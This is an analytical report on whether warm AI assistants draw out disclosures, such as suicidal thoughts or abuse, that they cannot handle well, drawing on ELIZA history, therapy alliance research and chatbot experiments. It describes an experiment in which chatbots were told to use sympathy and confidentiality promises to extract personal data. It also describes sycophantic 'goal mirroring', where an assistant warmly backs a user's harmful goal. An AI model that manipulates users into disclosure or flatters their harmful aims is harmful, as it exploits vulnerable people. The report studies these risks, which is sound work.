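# Does Conversational Warmth in AI Assistants Invite Disclosure They Cannot Responsibly Handle?

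## What does the question mean, and who confides in AI assistants?

People have confided in conversational computer programs since the first one. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first chatbot. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, a follower of Carl Rogers who mostly repeats the patient's own words as questions. People confided in ELIZA even though it was a very simple program. Today's AI assistants, general-purpose chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do far more, and people tell them about grief, abuse, illness and thoughts of suicide.

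Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* how simple the program was. It scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and used that keyword's template to split the sentence and fit the pieces into a stock reply. "I am BLAH" could come back as "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant, so the same template would handle a statement about a bad mood and one about a plan to die. If the program found no keyword, it printed filler such as "Please go on" or reused something the user had typed earlier, though it discarded nearly all other input.

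In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) tells the famous story of his secretary and ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he writes. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He does not report what she typed, so the story is good evidence that she wanted privacy but weaker evidence that she confided anything.

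The story grew in later tellings, including Weizenbaum's. In 1967 he took it to show that the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By his 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, he had concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry and Ciston also point out that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" in the sample conversation Weizenbaum printed, who talked unhappily about her boyfriend and her father. Archived drafts suggest that he tidied that conversation before publishing it.

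Details in the original papers complicate the usual summary that people confided in ELIZA although they knew how simple it was. New users were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, so some of what they typed was performed on request. Weizenbaum also wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He already saw "a certain danger" in how readily people might credit such a program with judgment.

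DOCTOR did express a little sympathy, such as printing that it was sorry to hear that a user was depressed. One anecdote isn't enough to tell whether such phrases led people to confide in it or whether the setting of a psychiatric interview did.

### Warmth, and what goes beyond it

Warmth here means the degree to which an assistant's words lead a user to infer good intent, friendliness and care, whether or not the system feels anything. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that goes beyond a kind tone to build a bond, by claiming feelings, sharing a supposed personal life or showing investment in the user. If someone writes that her father died on Tuesday, "I'm so sorry. What was he like?" is a warm reply. "I'm so sorry. I've missed you, and it hurts me to see you sad" is relationship-seeking, because it claims a personal attachment to her.

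Human-like cues, also called anthropomorphic cues, are a wider class than warmth. They include any feature of design or language that makes a system seem like a person, such as a name, a face, a voice or the word "I". A bank's recorded telephone voice, for example, is human-like but has very little warmth. An experiment that gives a chatbot a name, a face and a kind tone all at once cannot show which of them changed people's behaviour.

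Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information. Researchers measure it by how much a person tells and how intimate it is. These measures go back to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They compared personality to an onion. Breadth is the number of topics a person opens up about, and depth is how far they go into each one, from tastes and opinions in the outer layers to fears and shame at the core. People move inward gradually. At each step they weigh the benefits of the last exchange against its drawbacks, predict how the next will go, and continue if the balance looks good.

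Much of that movement depends on reciprocity, the norm that people should return something comparable to what they receive. If one person admits to a failed marriage, the other feels some pressure to confide something similarly personal. Sidney Jourard, who pioneered research on self-disclosure, called this the dyadic effect. Between people, it works partly as a safeguard, because each now knows something the other would not want repeated. An assistant that mentions its own bad days can create the same pressure, even though it has nothing at risk.

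The theory fits ELIZA badly, though, because the program offered no confidences of its own, yet the secretary asked for privacy after a few sentences. A rival explanation is that a machine may feel safe in the way a stranger on a train does. People tell such strangers things they keep from their friends because the stranger knows nobody they know and will soon be gone. If reciprocity drives disclosure, relationship-seeking should lead people to disclose more, and more intimately as the exchanges go on. If people instead confide because they feel safe from judgment, making the system more human-like could have no effect or even make them more guarded.

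Reliance, unlike a single act of disclosure, is a habit of turning to the assistant for support or for decisions. It can be healthy, as relying on a diary or a sister can be. It becomes emotional dependence when it persists despite bringing little benefit, or when it crowds out other people and care. Counting hours or messages is therefore not enough to identify dependence.

### What a serious disclosure asks of the listener

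Capacity to respond has five parts: recognising a serious disclosure, answering it safely, keeping it confidential, following it up, and referring the person to a helper or service able to treat them. Most disclosures need only one or two of these, but the following example needs all five. Late at night, a woman asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a carpet. She adds that her partner threw the glass at her, that he gets like this, that he goes through her phone, and that some nights she thinks it would be easier not to wake up.

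Recognition is hard here because the question is about a carpet. A reply that deals with the stain and adds a sympathetic word about the evening would be warm but would miss both the violence and the hint of suicide. A safe answer would ask plainly whether she is in danger now and whether she is thinking of killing herself, and it would not urge her to confront him. The immediate confidentiality risk is that her partner searches the phone the conversation is on, though the term usually brings to mind what a company stores and who can read it. Follow-up means finding out the next day whether she is all right, but an assistant that only replies to messages cannot do this if she never writes again.

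Referral would mean directing her to a domestic violence service and a crisis line. At a minimum, the assistant would give her the two telephone numbers. In a warm referral, the helper also keeps supporting her until she has made contact. In 1967, Weizenbaum imagined a script that would do a small part of this. It would conduct a hospital's first interview with each patient, using just enough medical knowledge to direct them to the right specialist.

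A writer could be good at sympathetic sentences and still fail on all of these counts. Three of them (confidentiality, follow-up and referral) depend heavily on how a company builds and runs its product, so better wording would not supply them.

### Four claims inside one question

To ask whether warmth invites disclosure that assistants cannot responsibly handle is to ask about several things at once.

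1. Warmth increases disclosure. Experimenters can test this by changing an assistant's tone, holding everything else fixed and measuring what people reveal.
2. Assistants lack the capacity to respond. Here the test is to give assistants disclosures like the one above and have clinicians judge the replies, and also to check what the product does with the conversation afterwards.
3. Warmth increases reliance. This takes weeks or months of observation, and some measure of whether the reliance does the person any good.
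4. Whoever invites a confidence takes on a duty. No experiment can settle this one. It rests on argument from professional codes, from law and from how far an assistant resembles the people those rules were written for.

The full worry depends on two claims, that warmth increases disclosure and that assistants respond badly to what people disclose. If warmth increases disclosure and assistants respond well, warmth is a benefit, because people raise problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If assistants respond badly but their tone has no effect on what people tell them, making them colder wouldn't help. Even if both claims are true, a defender of warmth could reply that a mediocre answer may be better than none, so the fair comparison is with what the person would have done otherwise, which for some people is to tell nobody.

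### Who turns to assistants for emotional support

Headlines on this subject tend to leave out which group a percentage describes. Gawel (2026) reported on one study for the medical site Healio under the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The study, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, published in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, surveyed adults who already used generative AI and found that 29.3% had used it for this purpose. Avi Blizovsky (2026) adds in the Hebrew science magazine *Hayadan* that the respondents were in Israel and that a single occasion was enough to count.

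The main evidence on young people comes from two American surveys led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND. HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025) reports the first. McBain's paper on that survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), gives the question wording, and Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* gives the dates. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. For American adults, there is Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), which covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude despite its title.

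| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain, February to March 2025 | 1,058 people in the US aged 12 to 21 | Seeking "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous" from generative AI | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 people in the US aged 12 to 21 | Ever using an AI chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, published 2026 | 584 adults in Israel who use generative AI | Turning to it at least once for emotional support or coping advice | 29.3% |
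| Elon University, published September 2026 | US adults who use the internet | "Significant emotional or social interactions" with a language model | 27% |

The Israeli figure looks the highest partly because its base excludes people who never use AI. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the week before their May 2026 survey. If those users sought support at the Israeli rate, they would represent about 19% of all US adults who do so. This conversion between two countries is rough, but it lowers the figure to the level of the youth survey. Elon's 27% is based on a wider definition, which includes people who confide in an assistant, ask it about important life decisions, or rehearse romantic situations with it. A third of this group, or about 9% of adults online, think of the assistant as a friend.

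Use rises steeply with age among young people. In the raw counts of the first McBain survey, 27 of 433 respondents aged 12 to 14 had sought such advice (6%), compared with 53 of 475 aged 15 to 17 (11%) and 32 of 147 aged 18 to 21 (22%). The last group is small, so its figure could easily be off by seven points in either direction. Use also rose with age in the November survey, where the odds were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. Overall use rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about nine months, which is more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, though the change in wording from "sad, angry, or nervous" to "mental health advice" could account for some of the increase.

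Distress matters at least as much as age. In the Israeli sample, the share was 29.3% overall but 47.0% among people in severe distress, as measured by a standard 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. Distress was the main predictor of use. People anxious about their relationships also turned to AI more often, but mostly because they were more distressed, and people who tend to avoid closeness used it less even when they were struggling. The survey cannot show whether the distress or the AI use came first. Either way, a disproportionate number of those who confide in assistants are vulnerable, meaning that their distress, age, isolation or illness makes a poor response or heavy reliance more harmful. None of these surveys counts disclosures of suicidal thoughts, but AI companies have published figures on them.

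In the November survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice called it somewhat or very helpful, and 42.8% asked at least monthly. The helpfulness ratings are their own, and someone can be pleased with advice that a clinician would find alarming. Most users (63.3%) had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, though they may well have discussed the underlying problem with someone. Users were more likely than other young people to have talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, so many of them used the chatbot in addition to care.

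Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found four reasons people gave for turning to an AI assistant: it is always available, it allows anonymity, it doesn't judge them, and talking to it doesn't burden anyone else. People who post about this on Reddit are hardly typical users, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Still, only the lack of judgment has much to do with tone. An assistant with a flat, clinical manner, for example, would be just as available.

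## What does rapport do in psychotherapy?

Psychotherapists need clients to confide in them, and researchers have spent decades measuring what a good relationship adds to treatment. Rapport is the bond and ease that two people feel in conversation. The therapeutic alliance is the wider working relationship, which also includes agreement on the goals of treatment and how to pursue them. Much of the evidence cited in favour of warmth is about the alliance, so its relevance to warmth depends on how much of the alliance is rapport.

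In a 1957 paper, Carl Rogers, whose style of therapy ELIZA's DOCTOR script imitated, listed six conditions that he thought were necessary and sufficient for a client's personality to change. Therapist and client must be in contact, and the client must be anxious or vulnerable because her experience doesn't match her picture of herself. The therapist must be genuine, must understand the client's experience as if from the inside, and must feel unconditional positive regard for her, a warm acceptance that doesn't depend on what she says or does. The client must perceive at least some of this understanding and regard. The claim that these conditions were sufficient was controversial because it implied that the relationship could produce change without diagnosis or any particular technique.

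An AI assistant's wording can lead a user to perceive understanding and regard. Rogers also required the therapist to feel them, so by his standard a convincing imitation would fail. In his theory, he asserts but does not show that the feeling matters beyond the client's perception of it.

### Why a bond is not yet an alliance

Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, restored the role of technique. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) describes an alliance with three parts: agreement on goals, tasks for the therapist and the client, and a bond between them. For example, the goal might be for a client to speak up more at work, and her task might be to keep a daily record of when she did and when she gave way. According to Horvath and Marx, both people in a strong alliance value the goals and accept responsibility for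 their share of the tasks.

Bordin expected the bond between therapist and patient to vary with the kind of therapy. He thought a pair who planned to meet three times a week for years would care more about liking each other than a pair who would part within three months. He also thought therapy needed deeper trust when it turned to "the more protected recesses of inner experience", the source of the disclosures that concern this report.

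Someone can have the bond without the rest. A man who drinks heavily might like and trust his counsellor and feel understood by her, yet have no intention of drinking less. Lester Luborsky, another early theorist, separated these into two phases. A client first comes to believe in the therapist as a source of help, through a warm and supportive relationship, and later commits himself to the work and shares responsibility for it. A warm manner mostly helps with the first phase.

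A patient can sincerely trust his therapist and still have doubts and fears about treatment that the therapist can't infer from that trust. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a conversation in which this happens. In their fifth session, a man in treatment for generalised anxiety tells his therapist that he trusts him, as the expert, to show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanks him but says they still need a common understanding of how to proceed. It then comes out that the man thinks the diary of thoughts he is supposed to keep is "damned silly stuff", and that he is afraid of what an honest look at his wilder younger self might do to his settled family life.

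Trouble in therapy also seems to start more often with disagreement about the work than with the bond between client and therapist. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures* analysed the records of 221 clients at a training clinic. Disagreements about goals and disagreements about tasks were each more likely than a weakening bond to end in a rupture, a temporary breakdown in the alliance.

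### How closely the alliance tracks improvement

Flückiger and his co-authors combined 295 independent samples, with about 30,000 clients in all, from studies of face-to-face therapy that appeared between 1978 and 2017. The correlation between alliance and outcome was r = 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. Two standard conversions make that number easier to read:

- Share of variance: r² = 0.278² ≈ 0.077, or about 8%.
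- Standardised difference: d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.556 / 0.961 ≈ 0.58.

Differences in alliance are associated with about 8% of the variation in clients' outcomes. The remaining 92% is associated with everything else, including how ill clients were at the start, what happened in their lives, and measurement error. The value of d means that if clients fell into two equal groups, one with good alliances and one with poor ones, the groups' average outcomes would differ by 0.58 standard deviations. If half of all clients recovered and half had a good alliance, a correlation of 0.278 between recovery and good alliance would mean that 64% of clients with a good alliance recovered, compared with 36% of the others. This difference looks much larger than 8%, but both express the same correlation.

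Earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, consistently put the correlation between therapeutic alliance and treatment outcome at 0.21 to 0.28. For therapy by internet, email, video or telephone, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275, from 23 samples with 1,178 clients. The correlation was weaker for people with substance use problems (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15).

Researchers have also examined separate ingredients of the relationship. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and outcome across 82 samples and 6,138 clients, slightly below the 0.31 that Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) had calculated from 59 samples. Positive regard, the ingredient closest to warmth as this report defines it, had a weaker association with outcome. In *Positive Regard and Psychotherapy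 Outcome*, Farber, Suzuki and Lynch (2018) combined 64 studies and found a standardised difference of 0.28, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. The figures can't be added together because the ingredients overlap; a client who finds her therapist understanding will probably feel accepted too. But they give little support to the idea that the alliance works because of warmth.

None of these correlations shows that a good alliance makes people better, because a client who feels better after three weeks will naturally speak well of the therapist. The correlation is 0.30 when researchers measure the alliance near the end of treatment and 0.22 when they measure it in the first five sessions, which fits that explanation. But this is weak evidence, because two things measured close together in time usually correlate more strongly.

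There is better evidence that the alliance itself helps clients improve. Across 66 studies, the correlation between alliance and outcome fell only from 0.25 to 0.22 after researchers adjusted for factors such as clients' initial condition and early progress, a difference that chance could explain. In other studies, which followed clients session by session, a change in symptoms tended to follow when a client's alliance improved. Because these studies compare each client with herself, the result can't be explained by some people being good at both getting on with therapists and getting well.

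No experiment has isolated the alliance's effect on outcomes, because nobody could ethically assign clients to a bad alliance. Randomised trials of therapy assign people only to treatments, so finding nearly the same correlation in trials (0.24) as in other studies (0.25) doesn't show that the alliance causes improvement. The alliance probably does help clients improve, but how much of the 8% is its own effect remains unknown. Warmth is easier to test in chatbots, because a developer can give randomly chosen users a warmer or a cooler version.

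### Rapport and what clients say

The largest recent test found no sign that rapport gets clients to open up. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to score transcripts of 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. They rated each of 119,233 client turns for intimacy on a three-level scale, then tested whether intimacy was related to rapport in the previous session or to what the therapist had just said.

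Rapport in the previous session had no relation to disclosure (β = −0.003), but the therapist's last turn was weakly related to it. When the therapist's empathy was one standard deviation higher, the client's next turn was 0.086 standard deviations more intimate. The difference was the same for exploration, meaning questions about the client's feelings and experiences. After empathic turns, clients also expressed more sadness, anxiety and fear, and slightly less enjoyment.

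This doesn't prove that rapport is irrelevant to disclosure. Chen and colleagues scaled every measure within each client, so they compared a client's sessions with her own average. That comparison doesn't show whether clients with better rapport overall tell their therapists more, and 37 people would be too few to find out anyway. The models also rated rapport as an outside observer would, and observers often disagree with clients about how close the relationship feels. The results for empathy don't prove cause and effect either. A therapist is more likely to respond with empathy when a client has already started talking about something painful, and the client might well have continued regardless. Still, if accumulated trust were the main reason clients disclose, some effect should have appeared in this many turns.

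Sympathetic wording by itself has a poor record too. An empathic reflection, the technique DOCTOR copied, restates what the client has said or seems to feel. Elliott (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between such reflections and how well therapy went. Their effectiveness depended on timing, delivery and adjustment to the client. This is consistent with the good results for empathy, because a client who rates her therapist as empathic is judging whether he understood her, and a restatement can miss her point.

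Clients hide a good deal even from therapists they see every week. In *Lying in Psychotherapy* (2016), Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber surveyed 547 clients, and 93% recalled being dishonest with a therapist. The most common lie was playing down how bad they felt, and 31% had been dishonest about thoughts of suicide.

In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences, above all being committed to hospital. Shame and embarrassment were the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

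More warmth would do little to reduce that fear. A client can be very fond of her therapist and still know that he can start the process of committing her. An AI assistant cannot commit anyone, so people may tell it things they keep from a therapist, whether or not it sounds warm. This is consistent with the reasons people gave on Reddit, which included anonymity as well as freedom from judgment. An assistant may therefore hear about suicidal thoughts from people who have told no clinician.

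Disclosure usually helps if the listener can act on it. A therapist who learns that a client is thinking of suicide can work out a safety plan with her, and one who learns that a client has been pretending to do her exercises can choose different ones. Disclosure is less reliably helpful when nothing follows it, and psychological debriefing is a cautionary example. This was a single session, soon after a trauma, in which a person went through the events and feelings in detail. Jonathan Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned hospital patients with burns to debriefing or no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others.

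The debriefed patients started with worse injuries and more distress, which accounts for some of that gap. Even so, there was no sign that talking had helped. Established trauma treatments also ask people to go back over the memory, and they work. These treatments do so repeatedly over several weeks, with people who have developed symptoms and a therapist who sees how the last session affected them.

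### What therapists do once a client has confided

The man with the diary shows how slow this work can be. He admits that he is afraid of looking at his wild side in therapy and of the consequences. His therapist says he is optimistic and that they should both be careful, waits ten seconds, and asks whether the man's wife is reading the diary. The man had thought of discussing it with her and now isn't sure he should. The therapist suggests that they might take this in steps.

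In about a minute, the therapist has slowed the disclosure and found a privacy problem the client hadn't mentioned. The woman in the first section whose partner goes through her phone has much the same problem. A more sympathetic reply that simply encouraged the man to write everything down could have done harm.

Therapists also challenge what they hear. A cognitive behavioural therapist may ask a client what evidence he has that his friends despise him, and a psychodynamic therapist may suggest that he is angry with someone other than the person he keeps complaining about. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) argue in *From Alliance to Nexus* that challenge drives change in every school of therapy, and that the bond makes the resulting tension bearable. On this view, rapport lets a therapist say something unwelcome without losing the client.

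Sometimes the client takes it badly and goes quiet, agrees with everything, or says the sessions are useless. Repair means the therapist notices this, brings it up, acknowledges his part in it, and changes the goal or task if necessary. Flückiger and his co-authors recommend doing this directly and immediately. *Alliance Rupture Repair* (Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2018) reports a correlation of about 0.29 between successful repair and outcome, based on 11 studies with roughly 1,300 clients. As before, cause and effect are uncertain, because a client who is already improving may be easier to reconcile with.

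A close bond can also make a client dependent on the therapist, though there is much less research on this. Bordin expected clients' anxieties about dependency to complicate the alliance. He thought openly dependent clients would need the bond from the start, while for clients who hate relying on others, it might get in the way at first and become necessary later. Geurtzen and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire for *Patients' Care Dependency in Mental Health Care* that separately measures leaving decisions to the therapist, needing contact with the therapist, and seeing no alternative source of help. Needing contact can be a normal part of treatment for a while, but seeing no alternative is more worrying because it comes closer to emotional dependence.

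The usual structure of therapy puts some limits on dependence. Sessions last about an hour, usually once a week, and both people expect the therapy to end. Therapists generally raise the ending well in advance, review what the client can now do alone, and agree with her on what she will do if the trouble returns. Professional codes also have rules about ending care. A client may still miss her therapist badly, but she has had time to prepare. An AI assistant that answers at any hour and has no last session lacks these built-in limits and this preparation for an ending.

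### Do users form an alliance with a chatbot?

Therapists and clients can form an alliance through text alone. *Responsible Relations* (van Lotringen, Jeken and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies in which human therapists treated clients in writing, mostly by email or messages. The average score on standard alliance questionnaires was 5.66 out of 7.

The best-known alliance scores for a chatbot come from Wysa, a mental health app built around cognitive behavioural techniques. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave 1,205 new users with symptoms of anxiety or depression a 12-item alliance questionnaire, replacing the word "therapist" with "Wysa". Users answered within five days of installing the app. Their average score was 3.64 out of 5, but scores differed across the three parts of the alliance.

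| Part of the alliance | Average score (out of 5) | One of its statements, with the average for that statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | 3.98 | "Wysa and I respect each other" (4.40) |
| Goals | 3.62 | Wysa and I agree about what I should work on (3.83) |
| Tasks | 3.33 | The sessions have made it clearer how I might change (2.92) |

Users rated the bond highest, and of the twelve statements, they gave the lowest score to the one about knowing how to change. Beatty and her co-authors note that the bond score is close to the 4.00 that 88 outpatients gave their human therapists in another study. They compared only the bond, and they didn't test the difference statistically. For the alliance as a whole, the text therapists' 5.66 out of 7 converts to roughly 4.1 on a five-point scale, well above Wysa's 3.64. The groups differ in too many ways for this to be more than a rough check, but it suggests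 that Wysa came closer to therapists on the bond than on the rest of the alliance.

The sample is another reason for caution. The app invited 67,215 people, and fewer than 2% ended up in the study. Some of the others didn't qualify because they lacked the symptoms. Only 226 participants answered again three days later, and their scores had not changed significantly. People who dislike a chatbot tend to delete it before anyone can ask about their alliance with it. Two of the four authors work for Wysa. Unlike today's general assistants, the app gave replies that its staff had written in advance, though software interpreted what users typed.

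A later study at the University of Sussex analysed feedback from 4,000 Wysa users. According to *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025), the university's report on the study, the researchers describe a loop in which users disclose something personal, feel grateful, safe and free from judgment, notice some improvement, and grow closer to the app. Users commonly called the app a friend, companion or therapist, and occasionally a partner. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, says the emotional bond starts disclosure, but warns that people may get stuck in a loop where dangerous perceptions go unchallenged.

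That report's headline claims more than feedback can support. Users who got better may feel close to the app because they got better. Therapy researchers have the same problem with the alliance, but here there are no measurements over time to help with it. The loop between disclosure and closeness also leaves open which comes first. If disclosure produces closeness at least as much as closeness produces disclosure, users could also become attached to a cool but patient program.

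People do report a bond with a chatbot, and a questionnaire is a fair way to find out whether someone feels respected or thinks the exercises make sense. In therapy, too, clients' own ratings of the alliance predict outcome (0.25) at least as well as therapists' ratings do (0.22). A defender of chatbots could reasonably hypothesize from this that the benefit comes mostly from the client's experience of the relationship, and that it hardly matters whether the chatbot shares the client's goals. To test this, researchers would have to check whether alliance scores predict later improvement among chatbot users, and Beatty and her co-authors did not measure improvement. A later section covers clinical trials, which test whether chatbots help at all.

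The goal items are the hardest to interpret. "Wysa and I agree" implies that Wysa could have disagreed. A therapist has a view of what would be good for the client and can object, and researchers can ask the therapist to fill in a separate form. Wysa had no view, although the clinicians who wrote its exercises presumably did. Even with human therapists, clients don't clearly separate the parts of the alliance. *Views of the therapeutic alliance* analysed 176 clients' ratings on three alliance questionnaires and found that they matched the intended subscales poorly. A good score for goals may therefore reflect general goodwill towards the app.

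Suppose a lonely man tells an assistant that he wants to stop seeing the friends who keep upsetting him. A therapist would first want to know more about these friends. If the assistant warmly helps him draft the messages to them, he can truthfully report on this questionnaire that they agree on what he should work on, which would raise the score. Cadena and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour goal mirroring and blame it on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them.

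They conclude that researchers should not use alliance scales for chatbots until a system can challenge users and repair the ruptures that follow, which they think no current system can do. They argue partly that real agreement requires earlier disagreement, which seems too strict. A woman who wants to get over her fear of flying and a therapist who treats such fears may agree within five minutes, and Flückiger and his co-authors accept that an alliance can form almost instantly. Real agreement depends instead on whether the therapist would have objected to a harmful goal. Researchers can test this in an assistant by giving it harmful goals and reading its replies, but they can't learn it from users' ratings.

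## Does a warm manner make people tell a machine more?

Several teams have randomly assigned people a warm or a cool chatbot and compared what each group revealed. Their results are easy to misread because the teams use "disclosure" for three different things: how willing people are to reveal something, how much they reveal and how serious it is.

Willingness is how ready people say they are to share something, usually on a questionnaire. Amount is how much they actually write, counted in words or in separate facts. Seriousness is how much harm could follow if the listener responded badly or the wrong person found out. Suppose a man reports that he would be comfortable discussing his drinking with a chatbot, then types three hundred words about his week, including one short sentence about the vodka in his desk at work. A questionnaire would measure his willingness and a word count would measure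 the amount, but only someone who read the conversation would notice the vodka. The worry about warmth is mostly about disclosures like that one, but few of the chatbot experiments measure seriousness.

### Sympathy compared with plain questions

The experiment that comes closest to isolating warmth began as a study of data theft. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, wanted to know how well a dishonest operator could use a chatbot to collect personal details. They randomly assigned 502 adults to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three language models with four conversational strategies:

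- The benign chatbot talked normally and had no instruction to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The user-benefits chatbot answered the person's request and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered and asked, but it added sympathy. It acknowledged people's feelings, offered support, told short stories about others in similar situations, avoided judgment and promised confidentiality.

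Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and they could choose any topic. Software counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation across 103 categories, from names to bank details.

The user-benefits and reciprocal chatbots make the best comparison because they differed mainly in sympathy. The reciprocal chatbot was the more sympathetic of the two, but it collected significantly less information than either the user-benefits or the direct chatbot, the opposite of what we would expect if sympathy drew out more. Zhan and colleagues found no significant difference in how often these three data-collecting chatbots asked for information. The reciprocal chatbot did collect significantly more than the benign one, whose users mostly revealed almost nothing. The researchers plotted these amounts without giving averages, so the direction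 of the differences is clearer than their size.

Sympathy did change how people felt about being asked. They saw the reciprocal chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the other two data-collecting chatbots, and they trusted it about as much as the benign one. Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefits chatbot. One person in the direct group said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot.

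People also gave the sympathetic chatbot more truthful answers than the blunter ones. The researchers checked a sample of answers against the recruitment platform's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefits chatbot, 4 to the reciprocal chatbot and 3 to the benign one. The software counted false details, such as made-up names, as personal information, which could account for part of the blunter chatbots' lead.

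Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the clear winner. That makes sense if the goal is to steal accurate data without raising suspicion, but it doesn't mean that sympathy made people reveal more. Sympathy alone may not explain the effect on perceived risk either, because the reciprocal chatbot also promised confidentiality. A businesslike chatbot that made the same promise might have reassured people just as well.

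Asking questions made far more difference to how much people disclosed than showing sympathy did. More than 90% of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot revealed something about themselves. Differences between the three language models also suggest that questions matter. One model often stopped asking after the first few exchanges, and it collected the least information. The one that collected the most tended to ask several questions in quick succession.

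How people are asked also matters. The researchers gave another 50 people an optional web form and told them filling it in would make a later chat more personal. Only 12 filled in anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. In conversation, one question leads to another. When one participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother had opposed the relationship and still did.

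Most of what people revealed was much less personal than that. The most common items were age, hobbies and country. Counting items also gives a home town the same weight as a diagnosis. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how much people disclose in one paid conversation, but weaker evidence about disclosures of grief or abuse.

### Warm replies and deeper questions

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, varied tone and questions separately. In their first study, 163 people in Italy talked to a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. One version had instructions to be warm and empathetic, another to be factual and unemotional, and a third had no special instructions. People felt closer to the warm version and found it more empathetic and more human-like. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms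 that help humans bond with AI* that the version with no special instructions scored much like the factual one.

The second study, with 158 people, combined the warm and factual styles with two sets of questions. Half the participants got small talk, and the others got personal questions adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, a psychology exercise in which two strangers take turns answering questions that grow more personal. The deeper questions increased disclosure, while the warm replies increased closeness to the chatbot. People who disclosed more also found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

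These last links are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the questions but not how much anyone disclosed. Still, they suggest that closeness can follow from disclosure. The feedback from Wysa users was also consistent with this. In a four-week trial of relationship-seeking, described in a later section, topic mattered more than manner. Relationship-seeking raised people's comfort with disclosing by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.7 points for emotional topics.

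Warmth shows more of an effect in studies that measure willingness to disclose. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (2024), a human-like conversational style made people more willing to give a chatbot information. Cheng (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, randomly assigned 388 Chinese students to an AI counsellor or to standard mental health information. Those who talked to the counsellor were more willing to disclose, and part of the difference was associated with a stronger sense of alliance. But the standard information wasn't interactive, so the students may have responded to having a conversation rather than to its warmth.

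Some earlier experiments more directly support the idea that warmth increases disclosure, and at least one contradicts it. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews several of them. Small talk from a conversational agent increased both rapport and self-disclosure. In high-stakes job interviews, though, applicants were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a warm, cheerful one, perhaps because they wanted an interviewer who took the job seriously. If so, the result is a poor guide to how someone in mourning would react, but it still shows that a warmer manner doesn't always lead people to disclose more.

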